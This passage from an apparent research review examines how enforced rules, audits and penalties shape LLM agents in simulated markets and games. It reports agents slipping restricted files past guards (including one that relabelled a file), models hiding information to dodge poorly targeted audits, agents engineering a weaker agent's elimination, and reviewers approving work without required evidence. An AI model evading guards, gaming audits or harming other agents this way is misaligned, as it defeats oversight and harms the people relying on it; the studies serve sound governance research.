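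This dependence on models is a problem in an open market, where the operator does not choose which models take part. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes experiments that place matched populations of agents under alternative institutions. Also varying the mix of models in each population would show how much a law's benefits depend on which models join.

### Rules that weaken as agents delegate

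The firms in the Cournot market received their rules directly, but many agents get their instructions from another agent, which may leave something out. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls the gradual loss of a rule's force "constraint drift". In one of its examples, an order not to delete anything outside one folder turns into "clean up irrelevant files", so an agent may delete the wrong file while following its instructions perfectly.

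*AppSci-Bench* (2026) measured such losses in a system whose main agent delegates coding to others. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the main agent failed to pass on a required detail that it had. The losses were concentrated in compliance review, where the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the rest 0.44. Delegating agents can also lose track of where information came from. In *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), a complete record of sources survived in only 178 of 840 groups of such agents.

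An agent's compliance with a written prohibition can also decline within a single conversation. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that a Mistral model's compliance with one prohibition fell from 73% at turn 5 to 20% at turn 25, while it continued to perform required actions at least 93% of the time. Compliance with several other prohibitions stayed high, so the decay depends on the rule.

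An enforcer outside the agents does not depend on their memory, but it has to check more than the final output. Li and colleagues replayed 4,979 recorded runs of multi-agent systems that handled private information. Filtering the final output reduced leaks in it from 27.2% of runs to 2.9%, but private information still reached other agents or shared memory in 68.8% of runs. Checking those internal channels as well reduced that figure to 4.6%.

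Because this was a replay, the agents could not react to the checks, and the test did not cover delegation of authority. Li and colleagues also found that the strictest policy stopped every forbidden disclosure but removed all the permitted information from the final output. A more selective policy kept all the permitted information and had a forbidden exposure rate of 1.7%.

### Who supplies the stakes?

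*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) objects that experimenters usually give language-model agents both a goal and matching payoffs. A penalty can change behaviour only if the agent acts as though the loss matters. In the Cournot market, the prompt ensures this by telling the agent to maximise profit and showing it the profit from each round. Models may also recognise a textbook game from their training data. The result shows that fines can influence agents with a profit goal, but it does not show what other agents would treat as a loss.

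Ordinary instructions are often vaguer. Anagnou and Salge describe a purchasing agent that is told by its company to "get a good deal" and also tries to help the supplier's agent, with no score for either aim. It is hard to predict which aim such an agent would sacrifice to avoid a penalty, or whether it would respond to the penalty at all.

Other experiments show how much the stakes given to agents can affect their behavior. When Abdullah X's agents had no rule about the restricted file, they never sent it out improperly if the permitted internal route offered as much reward as the external one. When the internal route offered only a fifth as much, they sent the file out improperly in 20.8% of runs. In Rehm's voting tests, a single sentence of framing could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

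The objection applies more to the absolute rates in these experiments than to comparisons between regimes. All the Cournot firms had the same profit goal, so that goal alone cannot explain why collusion fell under the enforced law. Many commercial agents will also have explicit profit targets. The result is harder to apply to agents with vague instructions, since a fine may matter only to the owner and not affect the agent until the owner changes its instructions.

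Anagnou and Salge suggest comparing vague instructions with explicit payoffs to find out what agents treat as a stake, and replaying logs from deployed systems after removing the agents' means of rewarding or punishing each other. Both tests would have to measure actions, because an agent may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, and then carry on as before. The Cournot study does this, since its score depends on what the firms produced and not on what they wrote in their plans.

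## Experiments that alter one rule or one part of the enforcement

The Cournot experiment of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues could not separate the effect of fines from that of reminders. An experiment can separate such effects by changing one element at a time, such as how often an auditor inspects or a single sentence of the law, while keeping the agents, their goals and their task the same. Other experiments keep the law and replace the agents to show which of the system's good properties depend on who takes part.

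These experiments produce conditional results, such as "penalties help only if an inspection can detect the violation". An operator can check whether its own market meets such a condition, but the average benefit of rules in someone else's simulation may not carry over to that market.

### Audits that can tell a false report from a true one

Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, simulated a group that makes decisions from its members' reports. Some members could gain by reporting an option that suited them instead of what they had observed. Han varied the quality of the members' private information, the chance of an audit, the size of the penalty and whether an audit could identify a fabricated report.

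With information quality at 0.55 and no audits, the group was right 26.5% of the time. A 10% chance of an audit raised this to 53.5%. Raising information quality to 0.65 without audits would have raised it only to about 40%, so in this simulation occasional audits helped more than making members better informed.

Han tested four penalty levels with audits that could not identify fabrications, and each improved accuracy by exactly zero. The figure is exact because the paired runs used the same random draws, so only the penalty could make a difference. The deterrence condition predicts the same result for any rule with zero checkability. Because Han programmed the simulated members to adapt to incentives, the result confirms the arithmetic but is little evidence about language models.

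Han used a language model to compare two ways of checking reports. The model had to solve a puzzle from clues passed on by others, and one report was correctly formatted but misstated its clue. A format check accepted the false clue, while a check against the original clue rejected it. The model found the right answer 50 percentage points more often with the second check than with the first (95% interval 30 to 70 points, from 30 pairs of runs). An online market could make the same mistake if it confirmed that every listing has a title, a price and a condition but didn't check whether the seller owns the item.

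There is little evidence that keeping better records helps by itself. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town of ten agents, all using the same Grok model, which could work, talk and vote but also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. In one test, the software signed every action and stored it in a permanent record that nothing used. The town averaged 8.7 crimes per run with the record and 12.3 without it. There were only three runs of each kind, and individual runs ranged from 0 to 33 crimes, so the difference could easily be chance.

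The record mattered more in a later test, where it could serve as proof. Agents could report a crime from anywhere, and a proven report brought a penalty. The simulation upheld 42% of reports without the record and 92% with it. The remaining 8% matched no crime. Over five runs, agents committed 118 crimes with the record and 154 without it.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues built part of this contrast into the experiment by taking the chance of proof without a record from police statistics in New South Wales. They also told agents in the record condition that a reported crime is always proven. They acknowledge that this statement may have reduced crime, with or without the proof itself.

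### Whether language models respond to penalties

Han tried to repeat the reporting game with Llama and Mistral models in place of the simulated members. The models reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, under every condition, so there was no dishonesty for an audit to deter. Han then stopped the experiment, as planned for this outcome. The gain from a 10% audit has therefore been shown only with simulated agents.

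Language models can lie for gain, as the sellers in BazaarBench did when they tried to list goods they did not hold. The models in Han's pilot may have failed to see an advantage in lying, or may have seen it and declined. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment suggesting that it matters how plainly the prompt states the payoffs.

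In one experiment, models reported how much each part of an input had influenced their answer. A verifier can test such a report by changing one part and seeing whether the answer changes, but it can run only a few tests. If it chooses the parts that the model calls important, a model can avoid being tested by calling nothing important.

Suppose two parts of the input each change a model's answer half the time, and a verifier can run three trials on one part, chosen from those the model reports as influential. The penalty is the squared difference between the reported and measured influence. Accurately reporting 0.5 for both parts still leads to an expected penalty of about 0.08, because three trials give a noisy measurement. A model that reports zero for both is never tested and receives no penalty. If the verifier instead picks a part at random regardless of the report, the expected penalty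 is still about 0.08 for the accurate report but rises to 0.33 for reporting zero.

When Zhang and colleagues explicitly described such payoffs to five commercial models, the models switched almost completely between honest reports and suppression as the audit rule changed. So language models can respond to audits, and a poorly targeted audit can lead them to conceal information. A market that inspected only the defects sellers declared would give sellers the same reason to declare none. Zhang and colleagues recommend auditing some items regardless of what was reported.

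In the Grok town, penalties had no visible effect on Anchor, the agent that received most of them. In the test where agents could report crimes from anywhere, Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. After half of all penalties, the penalised agent committed another crime within about one simulated hour. Anchor's profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its written reasoning Anchor treated being reported as more conflict. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that a penalty may not change an agent's behaviour unless it changes the agent's instructions.

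The paper's figures allow another explanation. An intimidation earned the offender 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so even if every report had been proven, the expected penalty would have been about 69 points, less than the gain. The deterrence condition requires at least 38% of intimidations to lead to a penalty, and no run was designed to test what Anchor would do above that level.

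Penalties can also fall on the wrong agents when the agents hand them out. In a public goods game, players choose how much to contribute to a shared pot, and in one version they can then pay to punish each other. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that this option raises people's final contributions by about twelve tokens. Among the language models it tested, contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. At several model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. By the deterrence condition, harsher punishment would then discourage contributing. An enforcer that applies a fixed law avoids this problem if its evidence is good.

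### Stronger models in place of rules

Some rules help agents share and interpret information, and a better model may not need them. Han tested this with a puzzle that had 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards, with no single card enough to solve it. A rule determined which worker saw which cards, and software checked the workers' notes before combining them.

A Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved every puzzle when four workers received four different cards each, but only 26% when three workers received two cards each. With the full arrangement, it also scored 58 points higher than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that made the same number of calls without it. The larger model reasoned better, but it could not use clues that had not been combined.

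The advantage disappeared for one stronger model. Han measured how much a working rule improved results, then subtracted the improvement that a broken version of the same rule produced, to exclude gains from extra steps or tidier formatting. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was zero in all three tasks, which involved keeping a shared record current, sending questions to the right experts and handling self-interested reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro could do part of the work without the rules, and DeepSeek V3.2 still gained a lot from them. This is early evidence, with ten pairs of runs per task and no second study, but it is plausible because the model had the raw records and could work out for itself the information the rule would have provided.

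A buyer's agent with a stronger model might likewise notice that a listing is out of date, but it could not see the seller's stock or stop the seller from promising the tablet to someone else. A stronger model is therefore less able to replace rules that restrict other people's agents than rules that help an agent read its own information. The seller's agent may also have the stronger model. In a set of high-conflict cases run by Abdullah X, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a restricted file past the weaker guard in 25% of episodes, while the guard that checked the file's original restriction let nothing through.

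### What the enforcer accepts as evidence

*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) changes a single rule about evidence in a simulated mining settlement. Saboteurs cut the supports of a mine face at night, and the face collapses days later. A tribunal, which is a fixed program, then decides whether the cause was sabotage. It can look for tool marks or go by what the inhabitants believe, for example that somebody maintained the face badly.

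The rule requires each inhabitant's warning that a face is unsafe to include the reading it replaced, so the tribunal can tell when a face went from sound to dangerous overnight and examine it closely. Without the earlier reading, every warning looks like an old problem, and the tribunal may skip the examination and blame an innocent inhabitant. Each version of the settlement produced 107 verdicts on faces that saboteurs had cut.

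| | Sabotage identified | Left unexplained | Innocent inhabitant blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings without the note | 35 | 28 | 44 |
| Warnings with the note | 75 | 28 | 4 |

If these verdicts had carried fines, 4% of them would have fined the innocent, down from 41%. The number of unexplained cases did not change, so the tribunal's improvement did not come from greater caution. Results improved in six of the eleven simulated histories and got worse in none.

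When Marsden and colleagues removed the notes gradually, false blame rose about tenfold, but an operator could easily have missed the fault. The tribunal issued the same number of verdicts, with the same share unexplained, and one routine indicator of its health improved. The fault showed only in the number of times the tribunal recognised a sudden alarm, which fell from 35 to zero.

Giving the tribunal more evidence sometimes made its verdicts worse. In another test, Marsden and colleagues made the tool marks unreadable. The tribunal then blamed an innocent in 60 of 102 cases when it had access to the inhabitants' beliefs, but left all 102 unexplained when it did not. Once a truthful eyewitness was available, access to the beliefs helped the tribunal make 16 correct identifications and no false ones. An enforcer that may issue penalties therefore needs a way to return "cannot tell", as Bulling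 and colleagues' monitor does, and should not blame anyone on weak evidence.

The agents in these tests were simple deterministic programs, but Abdullah X's experiment showed a similar dependence on records with language models. Only the guard that relied on an alterable record let violations through, and in 8 of the 32 episodes in which that guard blocked an attempt, the file still got out later. The condition that enforcement is only as reliable as its records is therefore one of the few here with support from two separate experiments and two kinds of agent.

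### The same law with different agents

Marsden and colleagues also did the reverse, leaving the settlement's law alone and changing the inhabitants. They fixed five properties in advance:

- The settlement has one official history.
- It refuses every invalid action and gives a reason.
- An agent that restarts can recover its duties from the official record.
- The settlement never accepts the same piece of work twice.
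- It never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

All five held in every run, while the agents' behaviour changed enormously.

| Change to the agents | Effect on their work |
|---|---|
| Every observation becomes a lasting belief | Accepted actions fell from about 17 per run to 6 |
| Agents stop in mid-task and restart | They resumed accepted work within 20 simulated minutes and repeated none |
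| A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, replaces them | Accepted actions in quiet runs rose from 16–18 to between 321 and 429 |
| A source they trust gives them a false tip | Each run contained roughly 900 futile actions |

The false tip concerned a load of ore that did not exist. Agents that believed it kept trying to act on it for a week, and the settlement refused all 5,455 attempts. Agents set to distrust the source made none. The law kept the falsehood out of the official history, but it did not stop the agents from wasting time on attempts that would cost someone money on a real platform.

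Agents also differed in how they responded to refusals. When another agent had reserved something they needed, the original inhabitants tried to get it about 40 times per run, while the language model tried one to three times and then stopped. An enforcer can block these attempts equally well in both cases, but a user would find the second system far more useful.

One could object that the five properties held only because the designers built the settlement to guarantee them. Marsden and colleagues reply that a database is also designed to stay consistent, and people still need to know whether it does so under load. This is a fair reply for four of the properties, which the agents' errors did test. The fifth was not tested, because all 2,581 of the language model's claims to have completed a duty were true and the settlement never had to reject one.

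The larger limit is that no agent had a reason to try to get around the rules. The law worked with agents that were forgetful, misinformed or simply different, in one simulated world with three runs in each condition. The experiment doesn't show how well it would work with an agent that relabels a file to get it past a guard, as DeepSeek V3.2 did for Abdullah X.

The enforcer itself never misbehaved either. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested a dishonest enforcer by dividing their town's agents among three organisations, one of which, the host, ran the platform. While the host was honest, its software refused every attempted crime. They then programmed the host to exempt its own agents, delete their crimes from its log and file false reports against others. The host's agents committed 71 crimes. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints about them but all 55 of its own false reports.

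The same tricks failed when each organisation checked every action itself and no organisation ruled on its own agents. No crime took place and no false report succeeded. This follows from the design, because the host no longer had a decision to corrupt and the agents had no way to attack the software. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also built the system they tested. Still, the experiment measures the risk to buyers when the company that enforces a market's law also sells in that market. The agents did not guard against this risk. Those in the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, though the host had upheld none, and nobody proposed removing any of the host's agents.

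### A rule that makes it safe to let someone fail

Even a perfectly enforced law can do harm if it gives agents a reason to hurt each other. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, looked for such laws with a game in which three agents hold a total of 12 units of resources. They have three rounds to contribute a required amount to a common fund. If the fund is short at the end of a round, a rule determines who is eliminated. Elimination stands for something like losing computing power or being shut down. If the fund is still short after the last round, every remaining agent is eliminated.

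Chen changed only the rule for eliminating agents and kept the agents, their goals and the game the same. The five versions of the rule eliminated the poorest agent, the richest, one at random, one chosen by vote, or nobody until the end. Combining 19 ways to divide the resources with 12 possible totals gave 228 situations. Seven groups of agents, each running on a different model, played all of them under every rule, for 33,924 games in total.

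In Chen's main example, agents A, B and C hold 1, 5 and 6 units, and the fund needs 10. B and C could pay 4 and 6 in the first round, and everyone would survive. Suppose instead that nobody pays anything in that round. What happens next depends on the rule:

| Rule after a failed round | Who is eliminated | Units left | Can the rest still pay 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the poorest | A | 11 | Yes |
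| Eliminate the richest | C | 6 | No |
| Eliminate one at random | A, B or C | 11, 7 or 6 | Only if A goes |
| Eliminate nobody until the end | Nobody | 12 | Yes |

(Under the voting rule, the vote decides which agent is eliminated.) If the rule eliminates the poorest agent, B and C can safely wait. A cannot save itself, because it has only one unit. B has no reason to contribute first. If B contributed all 5 of its units and the others contributed nothing, the fund would still be short, and B would be eliminated as the poorest. The same is true of C and its 6 units. So each does best to hold back as long as it expects the others to, and A is eliminated.

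B and C do not profit from this, because they still have to contribute 10 units between them in a later round, without the one unit that A could have contributed. If the rule instead eliminates the richest, a first round without payments dooms the whole group, so B and C both need that round to succeed.

Some models stated the strategy openly. In a similar game, one agent wrote that by paying nothing, "I ensure A remains the strictly poorest participant and is eliminated." Under this rule, the share of games in which groups eliminated a poorest agent ranged from 30% for GPT-4.1 nano to 87% for Gemini 3 Pro. The rule was not clearly the safest in any of the 228 situations for any model.

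Chen then deleted the sentence that told agents who would be eliminated, but left the elimination rule itself unchanged. This test used GPT-5.1, 17 situations and a single round. The poorest agent was eliminated in 81% of games with the sentence and 22% without it. Average payments rose from 29% to 129% of the required total when the sentence was removed.

Chen concludes that naming the loser drives the targeting and the payoffs do not. The experiment does not justify ruling out the payoffs, because deleting the sentence also removed the information that the richer agents were safe. Those agents may have paid because they could now be targeted themselves. Either way, deleting one sentence of the law changed the agents' behavior greatly, at least for this model.

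Hiding the rule from agents is a poor remedy. Over three rounds, the poorest agent was still eliminated in 65% of games, compared with 87% when the rule was open, because agents saw who was eliminated first and worked out the rule. Secrecy also removed the protection offered by the opposite rule, which eliminates the richest agent, and raised the share eliminated under it by 29 percentage points. Users cannot inspect a hidden rule either. It would be better to publish a rule that does not reward anyone for another's failure.

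Naming the loser had the opposite effect in Rehm's fishery, where agents approved an expulsion law far less often when they could see whom it would immediately remove. This may be because Rehm's agents had to vote for the expulsion, whereas Chen's only had to withhold a payment under a rule already in force. If so, agents may refuse to approve a harmful law but still exploit one they are given. No experiment has yet tested this with the same agents in both situations.

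### The safest rule depends on the models

The share of agents eliminated, averaged over all 228 situations, varied widely from rule to rule in every group:

| Model | Nobody until the end | Random | Vote | Poorest | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 16% | 18% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 40% | 76% | 71% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 15% | 32% | 34% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 13% | 13% | 16% | 29% |
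| GPT-4.1 nano | 0% | 9% | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 18% | 35% | 19% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 21% | 47% | 46% | 58% |

Changing the rule alone moved this share by 22 points (GPT-4.1 nano) to 58 points (Claude Haiku 4.5). Eliminating nobody until the end was the safest rule for six of the seven models, and five of them almost never failed under it. With Gemini 3 Pro, 41% of the agents were lost under this rule, compared with 9% under the rule that eliminates the richest, which was the most dangerous rule for four other models. An operator that had tested only the other six models would have adopted late elimination for Gemini 3 Pro with some confidence.

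The reasons for failure varied too. Under the voting rule, GPT-5.1 agents held back resources to bargain with, and in failed games they contributed only 5% of the required total in the first round. Under the rule against the richest, GPT-4.1 mini agents focused on not finishing as the richest. When they failed, the eliminated agent often took resources the group needed, and the survivors could still cover the shortfall in only a third of those games.

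All seven models are now behind the best available, and the game has three agents who cannot talk to each other, so the percentages will not apply to newer models or other settings. The finding that results depend on the model is better supported, because the best design also varied by model in Chupilkin's trading experiment and in Fei and colleagues' work on historical governments.

An operator that does not know which models will join could choose the rule with the best worst case. In Chupilkin's market that rule is central matching, where the lowest result for any model was 64% of the possible gains. The choice is less clear in Chen's game because random elimination and no elimination until the end have almost the same worst case, at 40% and 41%, though the second is much safer on average. A new model could also be worse than any of those tested.

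Chen proposes that operators test each rule with their own agents and resources before adopting it, approve it only within stated limits on failure and exploitation, and test again whenever the model, the prompt or the rule changes. This would work for a company that runs all its own agents. However, the approval holds only for the exact models tested, and agents in an open market may run on others. The market could admit only agents on models it has tested, but this would make it less open. Otherwise, it would do better to rely less on rules that work through agents' incentives, as all of Chen's do, and more on blocking specific actions, because the result of blocking does not depend on how an agent responds to the rule.

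## Whether agents rely on each other more under enforced rules

A law that blocks double promises makes unfamiliar sellers safer to deal with, but a buyer's agent benefits less if it still checks every seller as though the law did not exist. Testing whether enforcement changes this checking requires measuring how much agents rely on each other, which compliance scores such as Gaurav and colleagues' "trust factor" do not do.

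One way to measure reliance is to ask the agents. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents negotiate repeatedly and assess their counterparts after each game, for instance by scoring them on five fixed kinds of behaviour. But agents risk nothing by giving a rating, and they may not act on it. Choosing a partner is closer to acting on trust. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models could identify the most reliable of four peers from past interactions, and most did so over 90% of the time on one set of exam questions. On a harder set, two small models succeeded only 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. These models could draw on past interactions, which a newcomer to an open market lacks.

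Other measures of trust require an agent to risk something. In the trust game, one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return. The amount handed over measures trust, and the amount returned measures trustworthiness, which *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) estimates. An experimenter can also count the checks an agent skips or the reports it accepts unverified. More acceptance can be a bad sign, since Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *PROVE* that agents reviewing each other over many rounds gradually began approving work without the evidence their rule required.

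### Paying to check a teammate

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by how agents chose not to pay to check answers. Four agents must assemble a four-part password, and each knows the answer to one part. For the other parts, an agent sees only who has endorsed an answer. In each round it can pass, spend one of its four coins to work out another part for itself, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random.

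Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script that determined when its answer was wrong. Since some models are more cautious than others, Chen compared each model with a version of itself with no memory of earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game, counting only games in which D was right.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Memory, D always right | Memory, D wrong in the first game |
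|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable teammate, the four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4 mini cut back less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly cut back at all. After a single early failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked as much as it did with strangers. Sonnet checked no more after an early failure than with a perfect teammate, although Chen describes early failure as holding back trust in general.

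Later failures could also reduce trust that had already formed. When D failed twice after three good games, Opus averaged 2.51 checks instead of 1.33, and Sonnet 2.87 instead of 2.20. The models also differed in how they distributed their checks. After one early failure, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at D, up from 7% without memory, whereas the two Claude models continued to spread theirs over the whole team.

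Trust recovered more slowly than it formed, and most models did not return to their lowest level of checking within the 11 games. Recovery also depended on when the failures came. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D after failures in games 1 and 2, compared with 24% after failures in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. Chen concludes that clustered failures sustain suspicion for longer. But each model made almost the same total number of checks in either case, so the timing mainly changed which agents it checked.

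Chen argues from these results that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible is not a safety policy. In the runs where D sometimes failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.6 checks a game and survived 44% of the time, while GPT-5.1 made 1.9 and survived 84% of the time. Rounds in which nobody volunteered caused 99% of Flash's deaths. The argument is sound where delay is harmful, but this game makes delay deadly by design. Flash may also have done badly for reasons unrelated to checking. A stronger test would make the same model check more in some games than in others, and would include tasks where waiting does little harm and a mistake can't be undone, such as making a large payment.

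No law governed D's answers, so the trust in this game is what Minsky calls trust based on familiarity. The effect of a governance law would have to show in the version without memory, which cannot become familiar with its teammates. If the agents knew that an enforcer rejected wrong answers before anyone could endorse them, and the version without memory then bought fewer checks, it would be relying on the law. Chen's method could measure this, but Chen did not include such a condition.

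### Unimportant rules as evidence of enforcement

An agent that knows the law still has to judge whether anyone enforces it, and it can lose a lot if it finds out only by being cheated. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that "silly rules" let agents find out with smaller losses. These are rules, such as dress codes, whose violation does no direct material harm to anyone. In a market, one such rule might require a greeting at the start of each message.

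In the model, group members meet in pairs, a potential victim and a bystander, with one rule at stake in each meeting. Some members always punish violations and the rest never do. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if not. When the rule is silly, the victim gets 0 either way. Members can leave at any time for a payoff of 0, so membership is worthwhile only if more than half the group are punishers. The required share is higher if punishers must give up some payoff to signal what they are.

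Silly rules add meetings without replacing the important ones. If a share *d* of meetings concerns silly rules, a member has 1/(1 − *d*) meetings for each important one, or ten when *d* = 0.9. Suppose that 40% of members are punishers, but a newcomer initially believes that 60% are and gives that belief the weight of two observations. If four of its first ten meetings are with punishers, its estimate falls to (1.2 + 4)/(2 + 10), or 43%, which gives it reason to leave. It has risked a loss in only about one of those meetings, the important one. Without silly rules, it would have had only that meeting to learn from.

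Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if signalling is free, the loss from not knowing how many punishers there are shrinks to zero as *d* approaches 1. A newcomer can watch 1/√(1 − *d*) meetings before deciding, and the expected number of important ones is only √(1 − *d*). At *d* = 0.99, it watches ten meetings, of which 0.1 are important on average.

When signalling has a cost, the benefit depends on what members already know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 agents in three situations:

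- Where 60% were punishers and members were already confident of this, silly rules were only a cost, and groups with many of them shrank or collapsed more often.
- Where 60% were punishers but members had become unsure, cheap silly rules helped groups survive. With *d* = 0.9, about 75% of groups lasted 250 time steps.
- Where only 40% were punishers, groups with many cheap silly rules collapsed sooner. This was the better outcome, because membership was no longer worth having.

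Together, the last two results amount to calibrated trust, since the same rules led members to stay in sound groups and leave unsound ones. But the argument assumes that whoever punishes silly violations also punishes important ones, which can easily be false in software. A market could reject every message without a greeting and never check a seller's stock, much as Han's format check accepted a false clue. An unimportant rule is more informative if enforcing it requires the same records as enforcing an important one. For example, a newcomer could try to list a worthless test item that it doesn't hold and see whether the market blocks the listing.

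### Learning to enforce

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found that silly rules may also help by giving agents practice. Eight agents at a time collected berries worth 4 points each in a simulated world. One kind was poisonous, and an agent that ate it began to earn only 1 point per berry 100 steps later. The delay made it hard for agents to learn which kind was poisonous.

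Agents could also fire a "punishing beam", which took 20 points from the agent that fired it and 35 from the target. In some groups, eating the poisonous berry made an agent appear a different colour to the others, and punishing a marked agent earned 15 points. Other groups had this taboo on the poisonous berry and a second one on a harmless berry. All the agents started with no concept of a rule and learned by trial and error.

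In the detailed results of an earlier version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), groups without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Groups with one taboo learned to avoid it, and groups with two learned to avoid it better. Köster and colleagues explain that agents use the same skill to spot and hit an offender whatever the taboo, but have to learn each forbidden berry separately. The second taboo therefore gave agents more practice at enforcement, which taught others to comply. Some groups with one taboo relapsed into punishing innocent agents, but no group with two did.

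In the earlier version, total rewards were higher with the extra taboo only in the middle of training, because punishing harmless acts wastes points. The experiment measured enforcement and compliance, but not whether agents became more willing to depend on each other. The result applies to groups whose members do the punishing, and much less to a market whose software is already programmed to enforce the rules.

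Language-model agents may struggle to recognize enforcement from what they observe. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, placed a newcomer in a community that debated exam questions and enforced an arbitrary, unstated norm, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". When the newcomer broke the norm, members answered "No response.", so it lost the benefit of their reasoning. Newcomers that had only a memory of earlier debates largely failed to learn the norm, even with a frontier model. Adding components for inferring norms helped, but unevenly.

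The newcomers also copied habits that nobody enforced. When Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave some members wordy habits, such as opening with a sonnet, newcomers did not become more selective about which habits they copied. The strongest model's accuracy and compliance both fell by more than half. An agent that confuses habits with enforced rules could easily misjudge how well a market enforces its law.

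A governance law is explicit, which makes it easier to follow than Wynn and colleagues' norms, so an agent needs to learn only whether violations have consequences. To test the silly-rules argument directly, researchers could tell agents the rules, show some agents an unimportant rule being enforced, and count how many checks the agents then buy on strangers. Neither Wynn and colleagues nor Köster and colleagues ran this test.

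### Choosing partners and setting penalties

Enforcement may matter less if agents can avoid bad partners. *Trust and Normative Control in Multi-Agent Systems* (Urbano, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, 2012) compared the two approaches in a simulated market with 80 buyers and 120 suppliers. Suppliers could fail through lack of ability or betray a buyer when a better contract came along. Some buyers chose suppliers partly by their track record, some wrote penalties into their contracts, and others did both or neither. Buyers who did both set lower penalties for suppliers they trusted more.

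| What buyers used | Contracts fulfilled | Chances to betray that suppliers took | Average penalty (scale 0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70.8% | 21.7% | 0 |
| Penalties | 72.1% | 13.2% | 0.230 |
| Track records | 83.3% | 18.0% | 0 |
| Both | 84.6% | 14.3% | 0.096 |

Penalties raised the share of fulfilled contracts by 1.3 points and buyers' use of track records raised it by 12.5 points, and each effect was the same with or without the other. Penalties achieved less because most failures came from suppliers' lack of ability, which penalties cannot fix. They helped more when all suppliers had low integrity, adding 2.5 points for buyers who used track records, and made no reliable difference when all had high integrity.

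Track records also had a drawback, because buyers who used them returned to fewer suppliers, who then held more of their contracts at once and had over twice as many chances to betray them. Urbano and colleagues programmed how suppliers would respond to penalties, so the sizes of these effects do not carry over to real agents. The simulation also shows that trust reduces the penalties buyers demand, which does not show that penalties create trust.

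### Agents as witnesses

Agents can also take part in enforcement by reporting violations that no controller sees, such as a late parcel. Da Silva, Duran and colleagues (2007), in *Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, designed a court for such reports, partly because they regard intercepting every message as an invasion of agents' privacy. A judge program handles an accusation in seven steps:

1. It convicts at once if the witness is one of the system's own police agents, whose word it always accepts.
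2. It dismisses the charge if the rule does not apply to the accused.
3. It asks the accused, who gets a smaller penalty for confessing.
4. It looks for evidence such as a receipt or a log.
5. If that does not settle the matter, it asks other agents what they know.
6. It combines their statements, giving more weight to agents with better reputations.
7. It finds the accused probably guilty, finds the accuser to be lying, or leaves the case undecided.

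The verdict then changes reputations. A convicted agent loses standing, and so does an accuser whose charge fails.

In da Silva and colleagues' example, five agents say that a shipping agent changed its published schedule, and the shipping agent denies it. When every statement is a flat "guilty" or "innocent", their formula amounts to giving a witness with reputation *r* a weight of *r*/(1 − *r*). If the accusers' weights add up to *G* and the weights on the other side to *I*, the probability of guilt is

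*G*/(*G* + *I* + 1).

The accusers' reputations are 0.74, 0.75, 0.97, 0.57 and 0.64, which gives *G* ≈ 41.3. The accused has a reputation of 0.95, so *I* = 19, and the probability of guilt is 67%. The accuser with a reputation of 0.97 contributes 32.3 of the 41.3, and without that accuser the probability would fall to 31%.

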